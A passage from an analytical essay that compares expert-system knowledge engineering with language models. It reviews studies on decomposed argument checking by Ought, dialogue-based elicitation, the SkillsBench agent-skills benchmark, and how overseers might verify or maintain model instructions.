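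2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review.
3. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review saw one step without the others. Some decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others assumed that the subclaims were true and decided whether the main claim followed.
5. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

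Ought also ran two simpler versions, one without subclaims and one without any evidence.

| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The argument split into subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the pass mark for each version after seeing the judgments, which inflates the scores in all three rows. Two other pass marks it reports would have given 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51% in the last row. The quotations probably helped, but only the difference between the second and third rows measures the benefit of splitting the argument further, and Ought says its results don't show whether that difference is significant.

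Requiring every step to pass also rejects many sound arguments. The split arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so if judges passed each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, they would pass only about 64% of sound arguments. A more lenient rule lets more false claims through.

Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one setting and found that in eight of them, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation could not show that something was missing.

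Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", while clues to their real age, such as one being a college graduate, were scattered through the review. If *S* is the false claim, *q* a quotation and *t* the whole review, Ought describes such cases as

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q* and *t*) < 0.1.

A judge who sees only *q* and says "probably true" has reasoned correctly. The error comes from what the judge was not allowed to see, so a more careful judge would make the same error.

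Ought proposed larger trees and rebuttals in the second expert's own words, but had not tested either. It had also used GPT-2, an early language model, to split factual questions into web searches, and the system answered about 30% of a standard set correctly. Models have improved enormously since then, which raises the question of whether they avoid the problems that expert systems and Ought's judges had.

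### Writing in ordinary language

MYCIN's experts had to turn their knowledge into conditions and numbers, whereas an expert can now explain a judgment to a language model in ordinary sentences. Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *BC Protocol* that this changes what counts as good elicitation. They say knowledge engineers in the 1980s and 1990s wanted precise and complete if-then rules, while developers of language models want natural, complete reasoning. They also say researchers mostly compared interview techniques and paid little attention to who asked the questions.

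This is a fair description of what the engineers were trying to produce, and ordinary language does remove one source of error. The soybean team's formula could give a disease a high score even when a sign the pathologists considered crucial was missing. A language model could use the pathologists' own description instead of a formula.

Experts leave things out before anyone writes a rule. The colonoscopy surgeons spoke ordinary English to a resident and still omitted more than half of the decisions. A fluent account can have the same gaps as a rule base, and they may be harder to see because prose has no empty slot where a condition should be.

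Zou and Xu try to fill such gaps through conversation. A knowledge engineer who understands the field, but not well enough to take the expert's answers for granted, asks follow-up questions. For the most demanding questions, the engineer changes an assumption the expert hasn't mentioned and asks what would follow. The pair then edits a transcript into training examples for a model, keeping the hesitations and corrections.

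In a test on judgments about fiction, one expert produced 20 texts through dialogue and 20 by writing alone. Three language models scored each text from 1 to 5 without information about which method produced it.

| Quality | Dialogue | Written alone | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 | < 0.001 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
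| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Use of "what if" alternatives | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Information for its length | 3.02 | 4.07 | < 0.001 |

The huge difference in the first row is almost guaranteed, because the editors preserved hesitation in one set of texts and writers normally remove it from the other. The second and third rows matter more here, and neither shows a clear benefit. The texts written alone also contained more information for their length.

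Zou and Xu suggest that a trained interviewer would do better, and that their scoring may have missed assumptions implicit in technical terms. Both are possible, but the two researchers were the only expert and interviewer, and they didn't train a model on the texts. Their study provides almost no evidence that dialogue recovers what experts omit. The cricothyrotomy interviews are better evidence, since surgeons added many items when questioned.

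Cervera (2026) claims in *Expert Mind* that language models remove much of the burden of knowledge engineering. He proposes a system that would interview energy-company specialists before they retire and answer colleagues' questions from the transcripts. The specialists would still have to approve each extracted item, and he concedes that people who explain themselves poorly would contribute less. He has no results yet, so his accuracy figures are forecasts.

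A useful experiment would have experts explain the same decisions as rules, in prose and in a dialogue where someone questions them, then test how well each account predicts their decisions in new cases. If prose predicted much better than rules, the rule format was a large part of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. If prose and rules failed on the same cases, the experts had probably left the same things out of both, and only the dialogue might help.

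### Carrying out steps that nobody has spelled out

An expert system could not take a step it had no rule for, but a language model will often do something sensible without a rule. Experts may now need to write down only what the model would otherwise get wrong.

Developers already give instructions of this kind to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. Each set of instructions, called a skill, is a folder of written guidance, sometimes with scripts or examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills help agents on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Contributors drew the skills from their own experience or from public collections. A skill could explain how to do a type of task but could not contain the answer, and an automatic test checked whether the agent succeeded.

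Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before starting.

| Agent | Success without skills | Change with contributors' skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
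| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

People evidently supplied something that these models could use but did not write for themselves. But less of this was knowledge than the last column suggests. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. Others followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong.

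The average gain is probably larger than the gain on a typical task, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length. Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the gain, though, since the longest, most comprehensive skills raised success by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and standard ones. Skills of different lengths were attached to different tasks, so length may not be the reason for this difference, but the pattern fits the idea that experts can leave a lot unsaid.

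On the ten tasks with the largest gains, the skills provided explicit knowledge, such as working scripts with sensible default settings, the right data source and the required file format. Experts can easily state such facts when asked. The study therefore shows that models can combine stated facts with their own abilities, but it provides little evidence about judgments that experts cannot describe.

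Success fell on 13 tasks when agents had skills. After examining the failures, Li and colleagues blame skills that prescribed one "correct" procedure without specifying when it applied or offering a simpler alternative. MYCIN's tetracycline rule similarly lacked the reason that would justify an exception. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest fall, 7.4 points, is a difference of four successful runs, and some of the 13 falls may be due to chance. *SoK* (2026), reviewing an earlier version of the benchmark, reports a fall of 39.3 points on one task and calls for independent replication.

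Agents can also struggle to choose the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents attempted 84 of the tasks under several conditions. Even when the useful skills were available, agents succeeded substantially less often if they had to decide which skills to load or if irrelevant skills were mixed in. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites similar selection errors in larger collections. So even if an expert writes a good instruction for every situation, the model still has to recognise which situation it is in.

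SkillsBench could let models improvise because a test checked the result. Suppose instead that a model watches a colonoscopy and has to judge whether the patient is tolerating it, one of the decisions on the surgeons' list. It might learn to do this well from recordings without anyone putting into words what to look for. But an overseer who doesn't know what to look for either would need some other way to verify the model's answer.

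A track record could justify relying on a step that no one can explain. People trust a thermometer without checking how it works, because others have compared its readings with known temperatures. Researchers could compare the model's answers with what happened to patients afterwards, including patients unlike those it learned from. If the model stayed accurate, or reliably flagged the patients it was likely to get wrong, an overseer could reasonably rely on the step. If it failed on unfamiliar patients without warning, it would be brittle in the way expert systems were, and splitting the procedure into steps would not have exposed that weakness.

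### Checking an answer instead of producing it

MYCIN had to produce a prescription, whereas an overseer may only need to check one, which can be far easier. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but you can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, without knowing how someone found the numbers.

The multiplication is a complete check because it tests every requirement for a correct answer. PROSE, AT&T's configurator, could check a customer's equipment list for the same reason. If the overseer's questions cover only part of what makes an answer good, a wrong answer can pass all of them.

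An overseer therefore needs grounds for accepting each step and for accepting that the steps together establish the conclusion. In Ought's experiment, judges checked whether the main claim followed from its subclaims, and this check failed in the example about China. To notice the missing evidence, a judge had to work out what proving the claim would require, which is much closer to producing an argument than to checking one.

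Some steps also require expertise even with the criterion in front of you, as the non-experts who graded ProfBench answers found.

Ought's film experiment doesn't show whether splitting makes checking easier, because its baseline was judges with no evidence, who were bound to do badly. A better baseline would be judges who spend the same total time reading the whole argument, or the whole review, which might be only about 5,000 characters long. Ought set up a harder test in 2019, in which a judge could read at most 650 characters and question two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead. Each question went to a new judge, who had to decide which expert's answer to accept.

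Combining these designs would produce a fairly decisive experiment. Researchers would plant errors, including omissions, in a model's answers and give non-experts equal time to check either the whole answer or its parts. If the people checking parts caught more errors, that would show that splitting works as a method of oversight, however well or badly it has worked for building programs. If they caught more false statements but missed the omissions, splitting would be useful only alongside someone who can judge the whole. If they did no better, the time would be better spent reading the whole answer.

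### Making revision cheap

XCON was expensive to maintain because someone had to understand how its thousands of rules worked together. A language model can rewrite a page of instructions in seconds, and a developer can have it rerun old cases to see what changed. If this works reliably, the cost of maintaining rule bases may be a poor guide to the cost of maintaining instructions for language models.

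Skills have certainly become easy to write. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skills in 2026, compared with about 37,000 in a snapshot from that January, although some of the increase may come from a wider search. Reviewing them has not become as easy. Li and colleagues gave every submission that passed their automatic checks at least 30 minutes of human review. At ten minutes each, reading all the public skills once would take roughly 170 person-years.

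By the 2000s, pathologists using the Garvan successors could already add a rule in about a minute, but they still had to notice the wrong report first. Rewriting instructions faster doesn't shorten the time an error goes unnoticed, and it lets a mistaken correction spread sooner.

Models might learn to notice errors too. *SkillJuror* mentions a program that writes skills from records of agents' successes and failures. In software, an automated test can show that an attempt failed, but in medicine the outcome may not be known for months, if ever, and a model that judges its own work may share the misunderstanding that caused the error. The poor results of agents that wrote their own skills don't settle whether models can learn this, because those agents wrote the skills before attempting the task and had no failures to learn from.

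Researchers could test the claim by changing a fact that a set of instructions depends on, such as a recommended drug dose, without telling the model. They would then measure how long the mistake lasted, how many other answers the revision made wrong, and how much expert time the process took. If the model found and repaired the mistake from ordinary records, maintenance would no longer be the obstacle it was for XCON. If the model repaired the mistake in seconds but only after a specialist complained, it would save only the time spent typing the revision.
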